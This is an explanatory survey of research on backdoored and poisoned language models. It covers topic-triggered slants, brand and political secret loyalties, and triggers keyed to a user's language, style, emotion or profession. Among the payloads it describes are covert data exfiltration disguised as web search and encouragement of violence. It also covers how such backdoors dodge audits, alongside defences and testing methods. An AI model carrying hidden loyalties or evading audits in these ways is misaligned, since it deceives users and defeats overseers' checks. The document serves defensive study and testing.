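Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, treat a backdoor as an instruction that nobody types and that applies to only one topic:

$$
M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

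Here *x* is the user's prompt, *𝒳ₜ* is the set of prompts about the topic, *p* is the hidden instruction (the "virtual prompt"), and ⊕ appends *p* to *x*. For example, when a user asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan, the model *M* answers as if the user had also asked it to describe Biden negatively.

A stronger model, the teacher, answers questions about the topic with the instruction attached. The attacker then removes the instruction and keeps only the questions and answers as training data. Training a model on these pairs makes it more likely to give slanted answers whenever the topic comes up, even in new questions.

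Yan and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, an early assistant model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced 520 (1%) of its 52,000 training examples, then asked it 200 new questions about each topic. ChatGPT rated the answers as positive, neutral or negative, and the table gives the share with the intended slant. The last column shows results for the teacher, which received the slanting instruction openly.

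| Topic and slant | Clean model | Poisoned model | Teacher, openly instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 98% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

The poisoned model is nearly as slanted as the teacher in most rows, so the training passed on most of the teacher's slant. As few as 26 poisoned examples made 26% of the answers about Biden negative, and 52 examples made 40% negative. Using more than 520 examples did not raise this share further, because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a slant. A backdoor that slants fewer than half of the answers about a name may therefore be working as well as it can, so a tester should ask open questions.

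Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively because the pretraining text discusses it so much, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject. However, the teacher model also scored only 34% on abortion, so the poisoned examples were less negative. This may explain the weak result better than any resistance in Alpaca.

A test in which they mixed poisoned and ordinary examples gives better evidence that ordinary text about a name protects it. With 260 poisoned examples, 44.5% of the answers about Biden were negative. Adding 130, 260 and 520 ordinary examples about him cut this to 29%, 21.5% and 13%. The formula for common words, *m*/(*m* + *k*), gives similar figures of 29.7%, 22.3% and 14.8% if the slant shrinks in proportion to the poisoned share of the examples about Biden. Alpaca's original data had only seven examples that mentioned him, too few to dilute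 the poison much. A developer could add ordinary examples for a few prominent names, but not for every name that an attacker might choose.

Larger models were no more resistant. With a form of fine-tuning that changes fewer weights, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% in a model with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% in one with 65 billion.

The negative slant made answers worse, which helps a quality filter remove the slanted examples. GPT-4's rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its rating of answers to general questions stayed at about 5. When ChatGPT rated all 52,000 training examples for accuracy and the researchers kept only the best, about 9,200 remained. This filter was much better at removing examples slanted against Biden than those slanted in his favour. About 14 of the 520 negative examples survived, compared with about 106 of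 the 520 positive ones. The positive examples survived at a slightly higher rate than the training examples overall.

Asking Alpaca for unbiased answers after training had almost no effect. In a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, the same request reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% in a clean model.

### Code words compared with topics

Das and colleagues used the same three topics to compare literal and semantic triggers. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated some on the version with 13 billion.

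Two of the study's attacks, Huang and colleagues' two-part method and EmbedX, used literal triggers. EmbedX adjusts the embeddings of ordinary words to make them act as triggers. The trigger words were neutral, such as "truck" and "honestly", and appeared in questions about the topic. The study therefore compares "Biden" plus a code word with "Biden" alone, and the name itself is never the literal trigger.

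The other three attacks needed only the topic. Virtual prompt injection used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other two used answers from Llama itself, one through supervised fine-tuning and the other through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a type of preference training. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of every answer from 0 to 1, and the unpoisoned model scored 0.13 on all three topics. The table shows the scores of models trained to be negative with 5% or 100% of their fine-tuning data poisoned.

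| Attack | Biden, 5% / 100% | OpenAI, 5% / 100% | Abortion, 5% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part trigger | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.37 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.13 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.22 |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers produce negative answers more effectively than literal ones. Averaged over all conditions, the semantic attacks scored about 0.30 and the literal ones about 0.20, but the semantic average drops to 0.24 when virtual prompt injection is excluded. Das and colleagues attribute the lead of virtual prompt injection to the quality of GPT-4's answers, so much of the semantic advantage may come from the training text rather than the type of trigger.

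Two other high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Supervised fine-tuning had a clear effect only when all the data was poisoned, which left no ordinary examples to confine the slant to the topic. The study did not measure negativity on unrelated prompts, so those models may have become negative about everything. The highest score in the table, 0.61 for DPO on Biden, came from a badly damaged model that scored 0.21 on MMLU, compared with 0.46 for the unpoisoned model. MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so 0.21 is no better than guessing.

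Das and colleagues also tried attaching the slanted answer to an ordinary one in the training data. This raised average negativity from 0.37 to 0.48 for virtual prompt injection but lowered it from 0.21 to 0.17 for the two-part trigger.

### Why positive slants look weaker

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 before poisoning. One reason is that the model was already positive about all three topics. Das and colleagues add that the positive answers were harder to learn because they were less predictable to the unpoisoned model. Perplexity was 7.2 for positive answers and 5.4 for negative ones on Biden, 7.5 and 6.0 on OpenAI, and 6.1 and 5.6 on abortion. The gap was smallest for abortion, which was also the topic that virtual prompt injection slanted least. This fits the explanation, although it is based on only three topics.

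Criticism was more predictable than praise for the model, which is odd given its positive tone. Perhaps the positive training answers were so effusive that they differed more from the model's usual mild tone than the critical ones did.

The scale may explain more than either of these reasons. A score of zero means no negativity, so neutral and very positive answers can both score close to zero, and a model that starts at 0.13 can't score much lower. Yan and colleagues instead measured the share of positive answers, which rose from 35.5% to 73% on abortion.

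An advertiser may only need a model to recommend its product. In one test in *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was the phrase "fast food" and the payload was a recommendation for McDonald's. An AI agent chose the triggers and wrote the poisoned data. For these recommendation backdoors, 200 poisoned examples gave attack success rates of 94–96% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ten examples gave 31–61%. A clean model would probably also suggest McDonald's in some answers about fast food, so the lower figures are hard to interpret without its rate for comparison. After standard defences, the success rate often stayed above 60%.

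### What two defences achieved

Das and colleagues tested two defences that do not require knowing the trigger. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause irregular jumps. CleanGen runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead.

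The table shows average scores over the three topics and all poison rates for models trained to be negative, without the attached ordinary answers. Before poisoning, negativity was 0.13 and the MMLU score was 0.46.

| Attack | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part trigger | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
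| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CROW failed against the strongest attack and reduced general ability in every case. In one condition with attached answers, it raised negativity about Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. It also overcorrected some models trained to be positive, leaving them more negative than the original.

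CleanGen removed nearly all of the slant and kept MMLU scores at 0.44 or above, but it required running two models at once. Its trusted model was also the same Llama model that the attacks had started from, so a defender who has that model could use it instead, unless the fine-tuned version has some skill that the original lacks. The study does not show how well CleanGen works when the trusted model is a less exact match.

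### Three causes of brand favouritism

When a model favours a brand, users cannot tell why from its answers alone. The brand's name, or a rival's, may be a trigger. The model may instead promote the brand in every relevant answer, like the models that Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned without a trigger. Or it may be repeating what it found on the web.

ShayanShamsi, in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, provides small models for studying the first two causes. A model organism is a model with a deliberate, known flaw, on which researchers can test detection methods. Some of these models covertly favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi, and others do the reverse. "Broad" versions do so whenever a relevant subject comes up, while "narrow" ones stay neutral until someone brings about a particular internal state. A tester who asked a broad model only about Pepsi might conclude that "Pepsi" was the trigger.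 Asking about soft drinks without naming a brand would correct the mistake. (Models loyal to a politician come up in the next section.)

In the third case, the model itself may be sound. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) studied "generative engine optimisation", or writing web pages so that AI search tools will mention something. The experiment used 1,000 articles and 60 invented brands. In each test article, one rewritten sentence mentioned a brand once, without praising it or urging anyone to buy it. Five models then used passages retrieved by a search system to answer questions that did not name the brand.

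GPT-5-mini was the most affected model. When the brand belonged to the article's field and the question was close to the article's subject, GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 62.7% of its answers and recommended it in 45.3%. For broader questions about the field, it mentioned the brand in 35.3% of answers and recommended it in 24.6%. Llama-3.1-8B recommended the brand in 29.2% of its answers to the closer questions and 13.7% to the broader ones. Since the brands were invented, the models could not have learned to favour them in training.

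Kriplani and Wang assumed that the search system had already indexed the altered pages, but a real search engine might rank them lower or leave them out. The researchers suggested that AI search tools should require several independent sources before recommending an unfamiliar brand and should show which page each recommendation came from, but they did not test either idea.

Turning off web search helps separate this case from the other two. If the preference remains, it is in the model's weights. If it disappears, the retrieved pages may have caused it, either directly or by containing a name that triggers a backdoor. Giving the same pages to a clean model distinguishes these two explanations, because only the backdoored model will react to the trigger.

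### A worked name-swap test

None of these experiments shows whether a model reacts to a name as a string or to the person or company behind it. When Yan and colleagues tested other topics, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by only 1.5 percentage points in the model slanted against Biden. Negative answers about DeepMind rose by 5.3 points in the model slanted against OpenAI, which chance could just about explain with 200 questions. The slant was therefore narrow, but either kind of trigger would produce a narrow slant. To tell them apart, a tester has to refer to the same person or company in different ways.

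Suppose a business wants to build a shopping assistant on a downloaded model but suspects that the model steers customers away from Tallowby, a fictional accounting program, and towards its rival Quillmark. A third program, Ledgerine, serves as a comparison.

The tester starts by asking the same questions about each program, such as "What are Tallowby's strengths and weaknesses for a bakery with six staff?" and "Which accounting program should the bakery buy?" Real products differ, so some prompts should include a fact sheet that is identical for all three programs except for the name. When a question lists the programs, the tester should vary their order.

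The tester scores each answer on its sentiment towards the program and, separately, on which program it recommends. Both scores are necessary because an answer can be polite about Tallowby and still recommend Quillmark. If another model does the scoring, the tester should first replace the names in the answers with neutral labels, in case that model is biased for or against a name.

A difference between names is not enough to show a backdoor. The clean Alpaca model gave negative answers to 35.5% of questions about Donald Trump and none of those about Biden. After poisoning, the figures were 36% for Trump and 44.5% for Biden. A tester who saw only the poisoned model might have thought it fairly even-handed. The useful quantity is the change in the gap between the names:

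$$
D = (s_T - s_R) - (s'_T - s'_R)
$$

Here *s* is the share of negative answers from the suspect model, *s′* is the same share from a clean model, *T* is the suspected trigger and *R* is a rival. For Biden and Trump, the gap is only 8.5 percentage points in the poisoned model but −35.5 in the clean one, so *D* is 8.5 − (−35.5) = 44. A tester who has no clean model can put a newly invented product name on the fact sheet. Nobody can have trained the model to slant its answers about that name, so it provides a rough baseline.

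After finding a slant, the tester changes how the prompt refers to Tallowby. The table shows when a backdoored model is expected to favour Quillmark more than a clean model would.

| What the prompt contains | Literal trigger | Semantic trigger | General promotion of Quillmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Tallowby" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An alias with no part of the name in it | No | Yes | Yes |
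| A description, such as "the accounting program with the owl logo" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request for software advice from a shop on Tallowby Road | Yes | No | Yes |
| A request for software advice with no name or hint | No | No | Yes |
| A question about Ledgerine | No | No, or faintly | Yes |

For example, a clean model might recommend Quillmark in a third of its answers. If the suspect model recommends it 80% of the time when the prompt contains the trigger company's name, 78% with the company's alias, 71% with a description of the company and 35% with a road of the same name, the trigger is semantic. If the figures are 80%, 34%, 33% and 76%, the trigger is literal. Testing the road matters because company names also appear in addresses, email signatures and file paths, where nobody is asking about the company.

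If only the plain name sets off the backdoor, and neither the description nor the road does, the trigger may need both the word and the subject, like the code words of Das and colleagues. The model also may not know which product has an owl logo. The tester can check by asking it to identify the program in a separate conversation. The alias must share no part of the name, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment alone can set off a backdoor. The tester needs to score answers separately when the model itself mentions Tallowby, since that mention could act as the trigger.

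The results show what the model learned, which may differ from what the attacker intended. For example, the model that misbehaved after an instruction about ducks was trained on one wording but also responded to others. Intermediate results are therefore likely, with the description producing a weaker slant than the name. The section on changing one detail at a time covers how many questions are needed to measure such differences.

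The test also covers only the names on the tester's list. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's black-box check in *Spinning Language Models* has the same limit because it needs a list of candidate triggers. A business can at least start its list with its own products, its competitors and the public figures its customers ask about.

If the trigger is literal, the assistant's owner can replace "Tallowby" with "Product A" before the prompt reaches the model and put the name back in the answer. This works when the prompt supplies the facts the model needs. It fails against a semantic trigger if the model can identify the product from those facts.

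## Signs of who the user is

Name triggers depend on what a prompt is about, but a backdoor can also depend on who is asking. It could give people in one country, profession or political movement worse answers than everyone else gets to the same question. This is hard to notice, because people outside the group see nothing wrong and people inside it have little to compare their answers with.

A language model can react to a user's identity only if something in its input reveals that identity. An attacker who poisons training data must also guess what this cue will look like.

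| Cue | How it reaches the model | What an attacker can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Name or profile | The application inserts it, or the model fetches it with a tool | Likely contents, such as a company's email domain, but rarely the layout |
| Language | The user's messages | Everything necessary, since any text in the language will do |
| Writing style | The user's messages | A general style, but one person's habits only if samples of their writing are available |
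| Subject matter | The user's messages | The vocabulary of a profession, from its manuals and forums |
| Views | The conversation, often over several messages | Common positions, but not how a particular user will express them |

Only the profile identifies a person directly. The other cues are properties of the text and match the intended group imperfectly. For example, a backdoor triggered by French text would affect a student practising the language but miss a French engineer who writes in English.

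### The language of the prompt

In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that German, French or Italian triggered either an insult to the language's speakers or a wrong answer. With a 5% poison rate, the attack success rate was mostly above 90% on two sets of common-sense questions. On school science questions, it was 72–97% for three of the models and 26–63% for the fourth, GLM-4-9B.

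The false activation rate on ordinary questions was at most 1.8% in 71 of 72 conditions. In the other, a DeepSeek model with a German trigger produced the insult 40.5% of the time. The ordinary questions were in English, so the test did not measure whether a German trigger would also affect people who write in Dutch.

Wang and colleagues poisoned one set of common-sense questions used to train a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters. The trigger, a prompt written in German, worked on 98% of questions like those in the training data, but on only 50% of arithmetic problems and 5% of questions about everyday physics. The model apparently relied on the kind of question as well as its language.

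To widen the rule, Wang and colleagues started again with general conversation and trained the models further on prompts altered to make the backdoor fail. The average success rate across three chat models, three languages and six tasks rose from 37.6% to 49.6%. Results ranged from 88.6% for a DeepSeek model with French to 16.0% for a Qwen model with German, and the extra training weakened the backdoor in two of the nine combinations of model and language. They did not report false activations for this version.

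A tester can search for a language trigger fairly easily because the list of languages is short. Recognising the payload is harder. An insult is obvious, but models often perform worse in some languages anyway, so a backdoor that made answers slightly less accurate could go unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues suggest translating every prompt into English before it reaches the model, since an attacker targeting a small group has little reason to choose English as the trigger. They advise against doing this routinely, because translation loses meaning and leaves the model's knowledge of other languages unused.

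### Professional vocabulary

The triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* are combinations of one to five specialized words chosen to identify livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, or students of AI. One trigger is "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, and another is "gradient" together with "homework". When triggered, the model looks up what the application has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server, disguised as a web search.

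The researchers tested models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. Longer combinations worked slightly better.

| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Two | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Three | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Five | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The false activation rates come from 5,000 general requests, few of which were probably about Alzheimer's disease or livestreaming. A harder test would use requests from the same field that contain only some of the trigger words, such as a carer's question with "memory" but not "care". Without such a test, it is unclear whether the models learned to respond to the exact combination or to the field as a whole.

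Even a rate as low as 0.3% would help a tester, because a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. The tester would have to record the model's tool calls, since the visible answer looks normal. The warning sign is a request for stored user data followed by a message to an outside server. An application can block this payload even if nobody has found the trigger, by restricting which servers the model may contact or by not letting it read private data and send messages in the same task. The researchers recommend both measures but did not test them.

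### Writing style and emotional tone

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used six writing styles as triggers. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, with a 20% poison rate. The payload was an extra sentence sending the reader to a website. They then tested the models on customer support tickets, which were not in the training data.

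| Style | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 97.0–100% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Shakespearean | 94.0–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Poetic | 93.5–100% | 3.0–17.0% |
| Informal | 81.5–92.0% | 2.0–9.5% |
| Step-by-step | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% |
| Legal | 88.0–97.5% | 11.0–73.5% |

Biblical and Shakespearean English misfired least, probably because hardly anyone writes a support ticket that way. A Llama model with the legal style had the highest misfire rate, 73.5%, compared with only 13.0% on general instructions. Support tickets may sound more like legal prose than those instructions do. An attacker who doesn't know where a model will be used therefore cannot be sure how often a style trigger will misfire.

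These results also depended on control over the training process. Wei and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the payload on triggered inputs and penalised it on others, which an outsider who can only contribute data could not do. With ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the Llama model produced the payload on 1.5–50.5% of triggered instructions, depending on the style, compared with 63–96% with the added objective. Mistral, though, reached 58–92% with ordinary fine-tuning.

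In Wei and colleagues' scenario, the attacker writes the biblical or legal text and submits it as a ticket. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to recognise a style, but it provides little evidence about whether they can identify a real person or group by their writing. The informal style is the closest to how users already write.

Emotional tone worked as a trigger with much less poisoned data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters on general instructions and poisoned 1% of the examples (364). They used a language model to rewrite neutral requests in emotional tones, which they classified as pleasant or unpleasant and as strong or mild. The payload was a fixed sentence about humanity and AI. The attack succeeded 99.3–99.8% of the time on instructions and 98.3–100% of the time on two classification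 tasks.

To check that emotion was the cause, the researchers compared three versions of the same 200 requests. The neutral originals never set off the backdoor. The emotional versions set it off 93–99% of the time, depending on the emotion. When the researchers rewrote the emotional versions in a neutral tone, the rate fell to 0%.

They also added typical marks of strong emotion to 500 neutral requests. The table shows how often the payload appeared, averaged across the four models.

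| Request | Payload appeared |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% |
| Neutral, with capital letters | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed or normalised | 93.1% |
| Emotional | 98.4% |

Liu and colleagues' figures show that such marks can often set off the backdoor alone, although their paper concludes that they cannot. The models clearly respond to wording as well. A backdoor that these marks can set off alone is easier to find. If emoji set it off 31% of the time, adding them to ten plain requests would have about a 98% chance of revealing it.

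Anger is also a poor guide to who the user is, because a trigger based on angry tone affects anyone who is upset at the time. Such a trigger could still do harm in a complaints service, where many users are angry. The study did not test messages from real angry customers, which may be milder than its examples, some of which were shouted obscenities.

### A backdoor that depends on political views

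Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to respond to a user's views. A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. Here, the beneficiary was an unnamed politician.

The trigger required that the user hold extreme views and that acting on them would benefit the politician. The model then encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage and could suggest how. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant, even if the user named the politician or expressed an extreme opinion.

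The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. Some contained the full trigger and a harmful answer. The rest were near misses, in which the user either lacked the relevant views or held them in support of another politician, and the model refused. An additional training objective kept the model's answers to ordinary chats close to its original ones.

For the test, a different language model wrote new conversations with different kinds of users and writing styles. Selectivity is the share of near misses on which the payload did not appear.

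| Model | Activation with the full trigger | Selectivity, wrong views | Selectivity, wrong politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, trained without near misses | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Without near misses, the model learned a looser rule. Its 78% selectivity for views averages results from two groups. The model gave harmful encouragement to 5 of 100 users without extreme views, but to 39 of 100 users with extreme views against the politician. It had mostly learned to react to extreme views about the politician, whether for or against.

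The errors with other politicians also followed a pattern. The model encouraged supporters of one similar politician in 9 of 17 conversations and supporters of a more distant one in none of 11. These samples are small, and another model judged the answers. When Lamerton and Roger checked 50 judgements by hand, all five mistakes were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower. They estimate the overall error rate for other politicians may be nearer 13% than 19%.

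Near misses therefore make a backdoor with a semantic trigger more precise, as counterexamples did for Huang and colleagues' two-word trigger. This removes accidental activations that might have revealed the backdoor to a tester.

The loyalty took far more training to instill than a response to a fixed phrase. With the same method, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer an odd sentence about a sunset with "I love" and the politician's name after fewer than 900 examples. False activations peaked at 21% and fell to 1% after 16,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the loyalty's more complex payload. But its trigger was also more complex, because the model had to infer a user's intentions from a conversation. The experiment does not separate the effects of the payload and the trigger.

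### What auditors with different knowledge found

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor would have to know to find the loyalty. Their static methods used fixed prompts. Some asked the model directly about its loyalties, some gave it the beginning of a confession to finish, and others let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that improvises whole conversations with the model. The table covers the three models trained with near misses.

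| Level | What the auditor knows | Found by static methods | Found by Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3 | Also which views activate the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4 | The politician, but not the views | 3.3–6.0% | No clear difference |
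| 5 | Both the politician and the views | 4.7–16.7% | 40–50% |

The zeros are based on 150 answers per model at each level, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Under the static methods, an answer counted only if the model named the politician, the views and the harmful behaviour. A model can follow a rule it learned from examples without being able to describe it, so its failure to describe a backdoor is weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

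Petri could role-play an extremist, which is a better test. But at level 3 it still had to pick the right politician in only 20 conversations per model.

The success at level 5 is less impressive than it looks because some untrained models also gave answers that seemed loyal in response to extreme requests from Petri. The smallest untrained model did so in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its trained version. An auditor with access to only the trained version might have mistaken these answers for an effect of the training.

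Lamerton and Roger made a better comparison by repeating the level-5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static methods, the model revealed a loyalty to him in 9 of 50 answers, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. The difference points to the right person, but it is not conclusive with so few answers.

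An auditor who knows neither part of the trigger could try many combinations of politician and view. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately long list. Testing 50 politicians with 20 kinds of view, and holding 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. That is a lot for a small team, but Hughes and colleagues generated 3.6 million answers per model, though much shorter ones, when searching for fixed phrases. Including the right kind of view in the list may be harder than running the conversations.

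### Diluting the poisoned data

In the main experiments, about 65% of the training data was poisoned, far more than an outsider could expect to poison. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on the same amount of poisoned data mixed with increasing numbers of ordinary chats. They also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

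| Poison rate | Activation with the full trigger | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Poisoned among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | About 12 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | About 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | About 3 | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty persisted after dilution, and selectivity stayed at 98.5% or above. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the diluted models were even harder to detect. Given full details of the trigger, Petri activated the payload in 3 of 20 conversations with one of them and in none with the other two.

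Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring reliable, a strong claim to base on nine poisoned conversations. The monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample, but catching one is enough to start an investigation. If 1% of the conversations it read were poisoned and got the top rating, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A person would then have to read only about nine flagged conversations.

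The poisoned conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect because they openly encouraged violence. Training data for a loyalty that only made advice more favourable to a politician would look much less suspicious. Yan and colleagues' quality filter, for example, missed about a fifth of the examples slanted in favour of Joe Biden.

### Narrow and broad loyalties

A loyalty with narrow activation appears only in a few circumstances, such as a conversation with an extreme supporter, while one with broad activation appears whenever the model has a chance to help its beneficiary, whoever the user is. Lamerton and Roger place both on a scale that begins with ordinary backdoors, which have a fixed trigger and payload. Further along the scale, the model acts in more situations and has more freedom in what it does.

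A broad loyalty, such as favouring Coca-Cola in any conversation about soft drinks, should show up when a tester compares brands or politicians using any user profile. A narrow loyalty appears only with certain users, so the same comparison can show no bias if the tester simulates someone else. To find it, the tester must vary the user and the possible beneficiary together.

A tester looking for a loyalty has fewer candidates to check than one looking for a fixed trigger phrase, because almost any string could be a trigger phrase but only a limited number of governments, companies and politicians are plausible beneficiaries. Each candidate takes longer to check, though, because the payload may differ from one conversation to the next.

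### Account names, email domains and user IDs

None of these experiments used an account name, an email domain or a user ID as the trigger. The closest triggers were other text in the prompt. Hu and colleagues' backdoor reacted to a company name in a file path, and one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* required the user to claim an official federal affiliation. An email domain is also text when a user's profile is inserted into the prompt, so a model could probably learn to react to it.

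It is harder to predict how precisely such a backdoor would react. Fragments of a trigger can set off a backdoor, so one aimed at a particular person might also activate for people with the same first name or most of the same digits in their user ID. The loyalty experiment suggests that including near misses in the training data would make the trigger more exact.

An attacker can look up a company's email domain and may know a target's name. User IDs are harder to predict because the service assigns them, often after the model has been trained. An insider could still find out the ID of an existing account. A trigger based on that ID would affect a single person and would appear in a tester's prompts only if the tester used that person's real profile.

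### Profile-swap tests

A profile-swap test sends the same request with different information about the user. It should use the exact text that the deployed product inserts, including the order of the fields and any stored memories, because a simplified version such as "I am a customer from France" might not activate the backdoor. The form of a prompt can make a large difference, as it did with the German trigger, which worked on 98% of one kind of question and 5% of another.

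Suppose a housing charity runs an advice assistant whose prompt includes each user's name, email address, region and preferred language. A tester could take the question "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" and make the following changes one at a time.

| Change | What a difference in the answers suggests |
|---|---|
| Another email domain in the profile | The model reacts to the domain |
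| The original domain in the message instead of the profile | The model reacts to the domain wherever it appears |
| Another preferred language in the profile, with the question still in English | The model reacts to the profile field |
| The question in another language, with the profile unchanged | The model reacts to the language itself |
| The question in plain, informal, legal or angry wording | The model reacts to style or tone |
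| An earlier message that expresses a political view | The model reacts to the user's views |

Some differences between the answers users get are legitimate, because deposit rules vary by region and a good assistant may answer an upset tenant more gently. The tester should look for harmful errors, such as a wrong deadline, and compare the differences between users with those in a clean model, as in the name-swap test.

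Changing one detail at a time keeps the test small. Ten profiles, five languages and six styles require 19 versions of each question, or 380 prompts for 20 questions. Testing every combination would require 6,000 prompts. The smaller test would miss a trigger that requires two conditions together, like the one in the loyalty experiment, so the tester should also try the most plausible pairs. Testing for triggers based on users' views requires longer conversations, because some users in the loyalty experiment revealed their views over more than ten turns. Each test should start in a new conversation, because a cue from the previous one may otherwise remain in the model's input.

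An application's owner can also remove cues before they reach the model. If the assistant doesn't need a user's name or email address, the application can leave them out. A trusted model can translate a message or rewrite it in a neutral tone. Neutral rewriting reduced activation to 0% in the emotion experiment, although Liu and colleagues used it as a control rather than proposing it as a defence. Neutral rewriting would also hide distress that the assistant should notice. A user's views are the hardest cue to remove because they are often part of the question.

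## File paths, code and document metadata

An agent, a model that can read files and run commands, reads far more than a chatbot, which reads little besides the user's messages and whatever the application adds to them. When a user types "fix the failing test", the agent reads folder listings, source code, comments, error messages and commit messages (developers' notes on each change) that the user may never see. Any of this text can act as a trigger, and people other than the user wrote most of it.

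Metadata matters only if it reaches the model as text. That depends on the software between the model and the computer.

| Text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|
| File path or file name, including the extension | When the user mentions the file or a command lists the folder |
| Comment, licence notice or author line in code | When the agent opens the file, unless the software removes comments first |
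| Commit message | When the agent looks through the project's history |
| Author, title or date in a document's properties | Only if the program that opens the document passes them on |
| List of available tools | At every step, usually without the user seeing it |
| User's location or network address | When the application puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation |

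*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) puts its triggers in two fields of the system prompt, one for a location and one for an IP address. One trigger is a particular city and the other is a particular range of addresses. The researchers set off each backdoor by editing one field and leaving the other at a harmless value. A range of addresses can belong to a single organisation, so an address trigger could target an employer without naming it.

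### Code completion that misbehaves in one project

Attacks that target a victim through the text in their files predate agents. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) attacked models that suggest code as a programmer types. The payload was an insecure suggestion, such as an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. In the targeted version, the model was meant to suggest this only in a chosen project.

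Text near the top of a file often identifies the project it belongs to. In one project, the files opened with a standard line about character encoding, two line breaks and an empty comment, a pattern found in only 0.1% of other files. Another project had its name in a header comment, and a third imported a module named after itself. Before the attack, a model based on GPT-2 gave the insecure option a probability of 2–6% in these three projects. After the attack, the probability rose to 98–100% in these projects and fell below 1% in others.

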